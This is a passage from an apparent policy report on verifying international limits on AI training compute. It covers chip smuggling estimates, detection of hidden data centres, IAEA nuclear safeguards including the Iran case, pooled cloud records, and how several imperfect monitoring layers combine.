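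But court cases include only the smuggling that investigators have found and prosecutors have pursued. If they account for a quarter of the total, the share is 2% rather than 0.5%, and if they account for a tenth, it is 5%. Epoch AI's central estimate of 3% lies within that range, so it and NVIDIA's figure could both be right. Neither shows that smuggling is a "nonfactor", because smuggled chips may be a small part of NVIDIA's sales and still make up a large part of China's computing power.

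NVIDIA's position has also changed. Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

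### Estimating a total from two lists

If no outside total exists, the overlap between two incomplete lists can sometimes provide an estimate. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way by catching some fish, marking and releasing them, and later checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a verifier has a list of 200 data centres from satellite pictures and another of 150 from electricity records, with 60 sites on both. The satellites found 60 of the 150 sites on the electricity list, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all sites, then 200 is 40% of the total:

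N = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500.

Together, the two lists name 290 different sites, so about 210 of the estimated 500 are on neither. With numbers this size, chance alone could put the estimated total anywhere from roughly 420 to 580.

The method assumes that a site on one list is no more likely than any other site to be on the second. This is usually false for data centres, because a large site is easy to spot from above and also uses a lot of electricity. For example, there might be 75 large sites, with 60 on each list and 48 on both, and 1,050 small sites, with 140 on the satellite list, 90 on the electricity list and 12 on both. The lists would again have 200 and 150 entries with 60 in common, but the true total would be 1,125.

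The estimate leaves out sites that neither list could contain. If another 500 or even 5,000 data centres were underground and ran on their own generators, both lists and their overlap would be the same, and the estimate would still be 500. The total is therefore at least about 500, and the lists set no upper limit. Supply accounting can set one. If at most a million H100-equivalents are unaccounted for, they could fill no more than 100 hidden sites of 10,000 each.

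The verifier also has to know which entries on the two lists match. Epoch AI lists about 157,000 diverted chips and 33,000 resold ones. About 9,000 of the resold chips come from cases that appear on both lists. The other 24,000 come from a newspaper investigation, and nobody knows how many of them are also on the diversion list. If none are, the formula gives about 560,000 smuggled chips, and if all are, it gives 157,000. Even knowing the exact overlap wouldn't make the result reliable, because a journalist who traced a chip's export often reported its resale too. Epoch AI averaged its two estimates instead of using this formula.

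### How small a data centre can escape notice

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how detection becomes harder as data centres get smaller. They assumed about one kilowatt of power per H100. The last column below shows how long each site would need to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at its peak 16-bit rate.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this size | 12 days |
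| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 4 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 3 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. Their evidence is one test in which the researcher Joshua Clymer used a program to classify satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

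Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, which distinguishes it from an office but not from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. A data centre drawing 0.1 megawatts would be one of millions of commercial customers with similar electricity use.

A determined operator can hide larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, but they say nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Combining methods should help, because an operator that evades one may not evade another. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records of companies that supply other data-centre equipment, and inspecting declared sites for hidden rooms. Scher and Thiergart also suggest thermal imaging and sensors that detect underground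 construction.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge whether each method works for sites of each size, but they don't estimate how likely a hidden site is to be found or how long finding it would take. Epoch AI's database gives a rough indication of speed. Its coverage rose from 15% to 44% in ten months, but the researchers were mostly looking for sites whose owners file permits and talk to the press. Detection rates for smuggling can't supply these estimates either, because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments without revealing where the chips are now.

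### What to conclude when a search finds nothing

A verifier who has searched for a hidden data centre without success can update the prior in the same way as after a clean sample of chips. If p is the prior probability of a hidden site and d is the chance that the search would have found it, the probability afterwards is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

With a prior of 20% and a 90% chance of detection, this gives 0.02/0.82, or 2.4%. The calculation assumes that the verifier can recognise every false lead.

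| Prior | After a search with d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |

If a search had little chance of finding a hidden site, finding nothing should barely lower the estimated probability that one exists. Published research offers little basis for choosing d, the probability that a search would find a hidden site if there were one, so a verifier should report a range. With a prior of 20% and d between 10% and 90%, the probability of a hidden site after a search finds nothing is between 2.4% and 18%.

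Both p and d must refer to sites of a stated size in a stated area. A satellite search that would find 90% of 10-megawatt sites might find almost no 1-megawatt ones. Finding nothing would then be good evidence against a single site with 10,000 H100s, but would barely change the probability of ten sites with 1,000 each.

As with repeated inspections, a second search helps only if it could find what the first one missed. If the prior probability that an undeclared data centre exists is 20% and a search has a 50% chance of detecting it, a first search that finds nothing lowers the probability to 11%. A second, independent search that also finds nothing lowers it to 6%, but one that would miss the same buildings as the first leaves it at 11%.

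There may be some sites that no available method can find. Suppose the verifier thinks this is true of 30% of the hidden data centres an operator might build. Then d can never exceed 70%, and a verifier who starts with a prior of 20% can't get below about 7%, however many times they repeat the search. Going lower would require either a method that can find those sites or chip supply records good enough to show that too few chips are missing to fill one.

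## How nuclear inspectors handle gaps in their records

Nuclear inspectors have audited declared material since 1962 and searched systematically for undeclared material since the 1990s. They work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, member countries without nuclear weapons must accept these checks, known as safeguards. Governments declare their nuclear material, plant operators keep accounts of it, and the IAEA verifies both.

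### Drawing a boundary that inspectors can measure

Nuclear inspectors first choose a boundary where they can measure everything that crosses it. Many proposals for monitoring AI instead start with an instrument, such as a power meter, and then describe what it covers.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls the space inside such a boundary a material balance area. It can be a whole plant or part of one. It must be possible to determine how much material is in every transfer into or out of the area and, when necessary, how much is inside it. Material is measured at key measurement points, such as a plant's receiving dock, storerooms and waste outlet. Seals and cameras help ensure that no material bypasses these points.

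The size of an area depends on how accurately inspectors can measure the material, because a small percentage error on a large flow could hide a dangerous amount. A government can also ask for a special area around a process that involves trade secrets. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves without watching the process, much as the proposed gateway at a data centre's edge would record traffic without revealing its content.

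### The balance and its error

At the end of each accounting period, which is often a year, the operator measures its stock and calculates

unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The IAEA calls the difference between the amount of nuclear material on record and the amount found "material unaccounted for". In a store of sealed fuel rods, it should be zero because rods can be counted, and any other result means something is wrong. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, some difference is normal because every measurement has an error. The difference can be negative, which means the plant seems to have gained material.

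Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts with 200 kg, receives 1,000 kg, ships 950 kg and ends with 242 kg. The unexplained difference is

200 + 1,000 − 950 − 242 = 8 kg.

To judge those 8 kg, inspectors combine the errors of all the measurements into one standard deviation, σ. They usually investigate if the difference is more than 2σ or 3σ from zero. If the plant's σ is 2 kg, the difference is 4σ, and measurement error alone would produce one that large about once in 16,000 periods. If σ is 5 kg, the difference is 1.6σ, which measurement error alone would produce about once in nine periods. The inspectors would then have no statistical reason to suspect a loss.

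The IAEA expects an error of about 0.5% at plants that make plutonium fuel, or 5 kg for every 1,000 kg received. It expects 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for separate waste stores.

The same errors determine how likely inspectors are to notice a real loss of 8 kg:

| Standard deviation of the balance | Detection probability with a 2σ limit | With a 3σ limit |
|---|---|---|
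| 2 kg | 98% | 84% |
| 5 kg | 34% | 8% |

The 2σ limit detects more losses, but its false alarm rate is about 4.6%, compared with 0.3% for the 3σ limit. With an error of 5 kg, neither limit gives inspectors a good chance of detecting the loss, so a balance within either limit is weak evidence that all the plutonium is there.

Inspectors also add up the differences from several periods. If the plant lost 8 kg in each of four periods, the total would be 32 kg. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, so σ for the total would be only 10 kg and the loss would be 3.2σ. But if the whole error came from one badly calibrated scale, σ would grow to 20 kg and the loss would still be only 1.6σ. Uncertainty about the energy per operation similarly limits what a power meter can show, however long the verifier watches.

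All of this assumes that the operator's figures are honest. To check them, inspectors themselves measure a random sample of containers. They choose the sample size with nearly the same formula as for random inspection of chips.

### Goals with an amount, a time and a probability

Inspectors can't guarantee that they will notice the loss of a single gram, so the IAEA plans its work around a "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg, so the 8 kg missing from the example plant would be one significant quantity. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction.

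The time goal depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming the necessary factories already exist.

| Starting material | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months |

Finally, the IAEA chooses a target detection probability for its sampling plan, commonly 20%, 50% or 90%. The actual probability can be lower if inspectors might fail to recognise a falsified item.

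A goal for AI chips could have the same three parts. At their peak 16-bit rate, the 10,000 H100s in the running example could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 days. A verifier might therefore aim for a 90% chance of detecting a run of that size within 12 days. Even perfectly accurate monthly reports couldn't meet this goal, because the run could finish before the next report.

### Material that nobody declared

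A plant that a government never declared has no accounts for inspectors to check. In countries whose agreements cover all their nuclear material, the IAEA therefore tries to detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country, as well as diversion of declared material and undeclared production at declared sites.

The IAEA gave more weight to undeclared activities after it emerged that some countries with full safeguards agreements had hidden nuclear work. In 1997 it adopted a model for an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with cloth and analyse the dust. Individual particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across can reveal what kind of nuclear material people handled there.

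When a country has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA may conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, based on finding "no indications" of diversion or undeclared activity. The IAEA can't draw this conclusion about a country without an Additional Protocol, even if inspectors have found nothing wrong, because they lacked the access needed for a proper search.

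### Knowing what happened between visits

Inspectors can't be present all the time, so they use seals and cameras to keep track of material between visits. The IAEA calls the result continuity of knowledge. If an inspector measures the contents of a container, seals it and later finds the seal intact, there is less need to measure the contents again.

An inspector who finds a broken seal measures the container's contents to find out whether any material was removed, because the broken seal alone doesn't prove it. The inspector can do this only if the container is still there and the operator allows access to it.

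### How the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium

In February 2021, Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran also stopped providing early design information about new nuclear sites, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

In a 2021 report quoted by the International Crisis Group, the IAEA said that its confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge "had been declining over time", but it did not immediately declare that knowledge lost. That November, its director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that lack of access to a workshop at Karaj was seriously affecting the agency's ability to restore continuity there, The Jerusalem Post reports.

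In June 2022, Iran decided to remove all the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) says it lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, "which it will not be possible to restore". Inspectors could still count any centrifuges that Iran showed them, but would have no independent record of how many it had made.

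Inspectors kept visiting Iran's declared enrichment plants until 13 June 2025, when Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. After an agreement in September, Iran let them into several undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power plant and the Tehran Research Reactor, but not the bombed ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Iran declared the agreement void in November. New American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 stopped inspections again, and Bushehr was the only site inspectors visited between then and the IAEA's June report.

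In that report, the IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, of which 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's declarations and the plants' past operating records. Although these figures are precise, they describe the stock only on that day, not how much exists now or where it is.

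At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. For planning, the IAEA assumes that turning this kind of material into weapon parts takes one to three weeks. By November 2026, the IAEA had gone 17 months without verifying the material.

Outside evidence doesn't settle where the uranium is. In February 2026, the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile hadn't moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). Neither the images nor that impression establishes how much uranium is in the tunnels.

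Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the attacks began. The IAEA still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Without the location, inspectors can't define a material balance area for the plant.

Little had changed by 13 November 2026, when the IAEA sent member countries its next report. Inspectors had returned to Bushehr in September but had visited no other key site. That month, the agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) quotes Grossi as writing that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". Iran told the agency that talks on restarting inspections couldn't resume while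 the US president was threatening further attacks.

### How the IAEA words a gap

The IAEA uses different wording for each part of the gap, depending on what it can no longer establish.

| Question | The IAEA's wording | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How much enriched uranium does Iran have now, and where? | It "cannot provide any information" | Access to the uranium, so that inspectors can measure it |
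| Has Iran diverted declared material? | It is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" | A full account of the declared stock, with access to check it |
| How many centrifuges has Iran made since 2021? | It lost continuity of knowledge, "which it will not be possible to restore" | Iran's own records, which inspectors could check only in part |
| Does Iran have undeclared material or activities? | It can't give "credible assurance" that there are none | The Additional Protocol and answers to older questions |

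The IAEA doesn't say in any of these statements that Iran has diverted the uranium. The identified set for the share diverted runs from none to all. The agency reports its last estimate with a date and doesn't guess at a current figure.

If inspectors return and find 400 kg of the uranium enriched to 60%, they will still need to account for the missing 40.9 kg, which could be under rubble or somewhere else. That material would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. But the range of uncertainty would be far narrower than it is today.

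### What carries over to AI chips

Researchers on AI verification have used nuclear inspection as a model for several years. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* compares the staff that chip inspections would need with the IAEA's. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) looks for lessons in the IAEA's history and in inspections under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia.

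The comparison works best for the chips themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that computing power suits verification because it is physical, measurable and concentrated, with one company making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A verifier can count the chips in a data centre as an inspector counts fuel rods in a store. If the data centre starts the month with 10,000 chips, receives 500 and ships 200, it should end with 10,300, and measurement error cannot explain a missing chip.

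Compute accounting draws up a similar balance for computation, but the error is usually much larger. Even a 3σ limit at a plutonium reprocessing plant is only about 3% of the material. With a power meter alone, undeclared work on an A100 could reach 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity in the worst case. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a statistical limit and the second is an upper bound.

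The amount in a detection goal would also go out of date sooner for AI. The physics that makes 8 kg of plutonium dangerous doesn't change, but the Board says the computation used to train leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. At that rate, leading models would use 64 times as much after three years, and a threshold set to catch only today's leading models would by then catch many ordinary ones too.

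The biggest difference between nuclear and chip monitoring is that an inspector who reaches uranium after a year-long gap can still weigh it, while computation leaves no material to measure afterward. In the running example, the verifier could count all 10,000 chips the day after the three-day outage and still not know what they had computed. A finished model may survive, but the operator can copy or delete it, and a chip carries no trace comparable to uranium dust to show that it helped with the training.

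The verifier therefore depends on records made during the gap, such as a running total inside the chip or stored fingerprints of model weights. The Board also describes tamper-detecting power meters that could authenticate their readings and confirm that they had run without interruption. These would work much like the IAEA's electronic seals, but the Board notes that they couldn't verify the computation inside the chip.

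Experts disagree about whether hardware in the chips could do more. The Board reports that estimates for a system rival governments could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Without such records, the verifier cannot shrink the gap with a later measurement. In the running example, the 57,000 unmonitored device-days would add as much as 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of 16-bit work to every later estimate of what the operator might have trained.

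## Combining cloud records, inspections and intelligence under one agreement

One monitoring system may cover what another misses, so several incomplete systems can sometimes support a conclusion that none of them supports alone. The benefit of combining them depends on whether they miss different things.

If a developer trains one model on chips rented from four cloud companies, each company has a record of only part of the job. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that pooled records would reveal most such projects. It builds on *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposed that cloud companies help regulators oversee AI development.

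### What pooled cloud records could reveal

Suppose one customer ran a job of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at each of four cloud companies. No single job reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but together they total 1.2 × 10²⁵. To add them up, a regulator has to know that the same customer ran all four and that the jobs could have been training.

Cloud companies already collect names, billing addresses, payment details and internet addresses. Seferis and Fist suggest that the companies replace names with customer identifiers before sharing records with each other or a regulator. Each customer's identifier would have to be the same at every company and point to whoever ultimately controls the account. Otherwise, two subsidiaries of one developer would look like unrelated customers. Ansari lists ownership among the things that identity checks should establish.

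Each job then gets one of three labels: "training", "potentially training" or "non-training". If the customer declares a job as training, it gets that label. Otherwise a program compares the job's number of operations, operations per second and data rate between servers with set limits. A job that reaches all three limits is labelled training, one that reaches one or two is labelled potentially training, and one that reaches none is labelled non-training.

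A training run may be split into several jobs, so the limit for a single job has to be far below the legal threshold. For a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴, which 390 H100s could reach in a month at their peak 16-bit rate. A busy chatbot service would easily exceed that, so the jobs labelled "potentially training" will include a lot of inference. Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider an unnecessary inspection much less harmful than a missed training run. A classifier that uses chip telemetry could help inspectors decide which flagged jobs to examine first.

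The program next adds up each customer's possible training jobs across all the companies. It combines jobs that ran one after another, but combines simultaneous jobs only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. An inspector looks closer if the total reaches the legal threshold, or if the customer's computing rate would reach it within three to four years. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in three years would take about 1,070 H100s running at their peak rate.

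The total is best treated as an upper limit on the computing the customer could have used to train one model on those clouds. If it is below the threshold, the regulator can rule out a training run above the threshold there. A higher total could come from training one large model, training many small ones or answering a lot of requests.

Seferis and Fist say their method would fail if the parts of a training run could work almost independently, because they would exchange too little data for the program to link them. The experiments they knew of at the time had used models with at most a billion parameters, and they doubted that this kind of training would work for the largest models. Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to keep improving, which would make that doubt less justified.

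The method also depends on complete records. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training and that all of them take part. Chips that a developer owns would not appear in the pool, nor would chips rented from a company in a country that refuses to share records. Seferis and Fist reasoned through these scenarios but did not test the method on real records, so nobody has measured its detection probability or false alarm rate.

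Their figure of 10²⁶ comes from the US executive order revoked in January 2025. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises two laws that now apply. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP, including safety evaluations. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who train models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with penalties of up to $1 million. Both laws put these duties on developers, and neither creates a shared pool of cloud records.

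### Four claims to check

In an agreement between rival states, cloud companies can't be the only observers, because a government could control the companies or run its own chips in secret. Baker and colleagues split each of the verifier's two tasks, checking declared activity and looking for undeclared activity, into two claims. The verifier has to establish that:

- the operator described its declared work accurately;
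- the declared work complies with the rules;
- the declared chips did no other work on a large scale;
- the operator has no large undeclared clusters.

If all four claims are true, the operator has complied, at least for large-scale computing. But an operator that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one check, and will probably choose the weakest. Suppose the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a false declaration, a 90% chance of catching each of the next two violations and a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster. The whole system then has about a 30% chance of catching the operator, and improving the first three checks to 99% would not change that.

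### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers", three that use devices and three that rely on people. Each layer is a set of related methods that could in principle check all four claims.

| Layer | What it observes | Gap in other layers that it helps fill |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The code, data and models that chips use | Taps and sensors can only infer these from outside |
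| Network taps | A sample of the data that chips exchange | Chips' own security features may have flaws |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power draw, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Some work sends no traffic past a tap |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Devices at declared sites can't reveal a secret site |
| Interviews | What employees reveal unintentionally | Some employees would never come forward |
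| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | The other layers mostly need the operator's cooperation |

The sensor layer would also require re-running samples of the work on trusted computers. To deal with undeclared clusters, the device layers would add tracking of chips from the factory onward, or chips and servers that block unapproved work.

Monitoring that relies on people can also protect monitoring that relies on devices. An operator that wanted to tamper with its chips might need engineers to find a flaw, technicians to open the servers or a manufacturer to alter the design, and each person involved could reveal the tampering.

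The more people a violation involves, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4. If each had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With only 20 people, it would be 18%. A government could choose a small group for its loyalty, which would also make each member less likely to report, and AI systems may eventually replace many of the engineers.

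Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", but nobody has tested them together. They expect operators could get around the device layers until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. The layers based on people could start much sooner, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

### Three designs compared

Scher and Thiergart rely more on physical access than Baker and colleagues, who treat cameras and inspections for hidden clusters as supplements to their six layers. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments agreed, whereas most of the technical methods need years of development. But to look for hidden chips, inspectors first need a suspect site to visit.

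The two papers agree that tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret buildings. A satellite may not detect a small data centre, but a register of chips would still show that the centre's chips were missing.

Cankaya's system overview is narrower but more detailed. It excludes undeclared sites, so even if the system worked perfectly, it would not stop an operator with a hidden cluster. An agreement based on this system would need chip tracking or intelligence work to check the last of the four claims.

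### Where a treaty draws its boundary

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses cluster size to determine which chips can go unmonitored. Its draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. To support these rules, the agreement would prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

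At their peak 16-bit rate, 16 H100s can perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP a day.

| Amount of computation | Time on 16 H100s at peak | At 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP, a small research experiment | 18 hours | 44 hours |
| 10²² FLOP, where monitoring would begin | 7 days | 18 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban would begin | 2 years | 5 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold | 20 years | 50 years |

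The size limit therefore supports the ban much better than it supports the monitoring rule. One exempt cluster would need at least two years to reach the banned level, but could cross the monitoring threshold in about a week without any inspector knowing.

The total for all exempt clusters is much larger, but it depends on an assumption because there seems to be no public count of them. The next table uses Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

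| Assumed share of the world's AI chips in exempt clusters | H100-equivalents | Number of clusters, if each has 16 | Most computation in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,200 | About 1,260 | 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1% | 202,000 | About 12,600 | 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 5% | 1.01 million | About 63,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Even the total in the first row is 630 times the ban's threshold. But these totals greatly overstate what any one project could do, because the chips would belong to many unconnected universities, companies and individuals.

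Scattered chips are also worse at training than the same number in one building. Sending DeepSeek-R1's gradients once over a 100-megabit internet connection would take 29 hours, while chips exchange them every few seconds in ordinary training. Memory is also a limit, because sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, slightly less than DeepSeek-R1's parameters need at two bytes each, and training needs several times more.

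These obstacles reduce the usable capacity but don't eliminate it. Rahman simulated training across many small, weakly connected sites and concluded that together they could exceed existing thresholds, although the simulation extrapolates well beyond any tested scale.

A treaty could instead define a cluster by who controls it, as Baker and colleagues do. Chips in different places would then count together if one organisation ran them. A verifier would need a reliable record of ownership as well as a count of the chips in each building.

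Any fixed limit will also become too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They propose restricting research into better algorithms partly to stop the required computation from falling.

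### When two monitors miss the same cases

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of violations. If their misses are independent, so that a miss by one says nothing about the other, together they miss

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

If two monitors each miss 20% of cases, and they miss exactly the same ones, together they still miss 20% and the second monitor adds nothing. The miss rates alone aren't enough to tell how much their misses overlap. With miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share that both miss can be anything from max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) to min(m₁, m₂), which here is zero to 20%.

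Monitors often miss some violations for shared reasons and others independently. Suppose 10% of violations are of a kind that no available monitor can detect, and each monitor also misses one in nine of the rest, independently of the others. Each monitor still misses 20% of violations overall.

| Number of monitors | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with a shared blind spot of 10% | Missed by all, if they miss the same cases |
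|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 10.0% | 20% |

When monitors share a blind spot, adding a second one provides nearly all the benefit of using several. Going from three monitors to six lowers the miss rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Shared blind spots are easy to create by accident. Power meters and network taps have different technical weaknesses, but if the verifier installs them only at declared sites, both will miss a hidden data centre. Whistleblower programmes and interviews may both fail if only a few loyal people know about a project.

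Evading one monitor can instead make detection by another more likely. Baker and colleagues give the example of an operator that puts a data centre underwater to avoid satellites. Few companies have built one, so the operator may have to hire one of them, which gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies another chance to learn of the project. In such cases, the monitors together may miss less than 4%.

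A verifier could stage violations and test both monitors on them to estimate how often both miss the same one. If each missed 20 out of 100, the important number would be how many both missed. That estimate could still be too optimistic, because a real operator would try to choose a violation that both miss.

Combining monitors also changes the false alarm rate. If two monitors each wrongly flag 3% of permitted jobs and their errors are independent, investigating every job that either flags raises the rate to 5.9%. Investigating only jobs that both flag lowers it to 0.09%, but the verifier then misses 36% of violations, because a violation escapes investigation if either monitor misses it.

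### Limits that don't require independence

Upper limits on hidden computation are easier to combine. Suppose a power record shows that the 10,000 H100s in the running example did at most 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared work in a month, and a separate account of verified work shows that they did at most 5 × 10²⁴. If the assumptions behind both limits are true, the hidden amount can't exceed the lower limit of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even if the two methods share a sensor or a weakness.

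The identified set contains only the values that fit both kinds of evidence. Suppose a whistleblower then supplies authentic records of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared work on those chips in that month. The set narrows to values between 2 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the records instead showed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, no value would fit all the evidence, so at least one assumption must be wrong. The verifier should find out which before reporting any limit.

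In practice, many limits hold only with a stated probability. If each of two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%, however the two are related, so the combined limit is right at least 90% of the time. With six such limits, the guarantee falls to 70%, so a weak source of evidence may not tighten the combined limit enough to justify the loss of confidence.

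Limits can be intersected only if they cover the same chips over the same period, while limits on different chips have to be added. If supply records show that the operator could have at most 500 undeclared H100s, those chips could perform up to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the month. Adding this to the original limit of 5 × 10²⁴ for the declared chips gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the operator as a whole. A better power meter would not reduce the amount added for undeclared chips.

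### Large violations and small ones

The case for combining layers of monitoring is strongest for large training runs. A run on thousands of chips lasts for months, uses megawatts of power and usually involves hundreds of people. An operator could hide some of this, but would have to hide the run from satellites, suppliers, employees and foreign intelligence agencies at the same time. Each may have only a moderate chance of detecting it, but what they miss differs enough that hiding everything should be hard. This conclusion is a judgement about how the layers would interact and has not been measured.

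Research can require far fewer chips. About half the innovations in Barnett's study needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, which would fit in half of one exempt cluster under the draft agreement. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Monitoring every larger cluster would not detect these experiments, because they could run entirely on clusters below the size limit.

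Scher notes, however, that many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, so researchers need to test them in bigger experiments, which are easier to detect. A verifier could also watch people instead of chips. Scher thinks that tens of thousands of people, perhaps only thousands, have the skills to advance frontier AI. That small number makes interviews, whistleblower rewards and auditors inside AI companies more practical, at least until AI systems can do the research themselves.

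Running a finished model is similarly hard to monitor. Cankaya's figure of 385,000 tokens a second for 256 H100s implies about 24,000 for 16 H100s, enough for several hundred conversations at once if the model fits in the 16 chips' memory. Baker and colleagues doubt that sensors or personnel could reliably reveal such small-scale use, because it could fall within the sensors' margin of error and involve very few people.

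They think controlling the model itself is more promising. Chip security features or network taps might ensure that a model's weights stay encrypted and work only on monitored chips. The verifier would then check for copies of one model instead of watching every small cluster. This can't work for models that developers have already released openly, because anyone can have a copy.

For now, an agreement that combined these layers could aim to detect large training runs, though the device layers still need years of work. Confirming that nobody is doing forbidden research or running a forbidden model would require nearly complete coverage of chips, people or copies of models, and no published design comes close to that.

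### The cost to confidentiality

Wider coverage also exposes more information about AI companies. Pooled cloud records would show a regulator roughly when each large AI company was training and how much computing it used. Replacing customer names with identifiers would hide little, since only a few companies run jobs that large. But the records, most of which cloud companies already keep, contain no code, training data or conversations.

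More detailed monitoring creates bigger security and legal problems. Network taps may require an operator to share its encryption keys, which can weaken its security. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) argues that such monitoring raises constitutional concerns in the United States if it requires access to users' encrypted data or forces companies to build ways of decrypting it.

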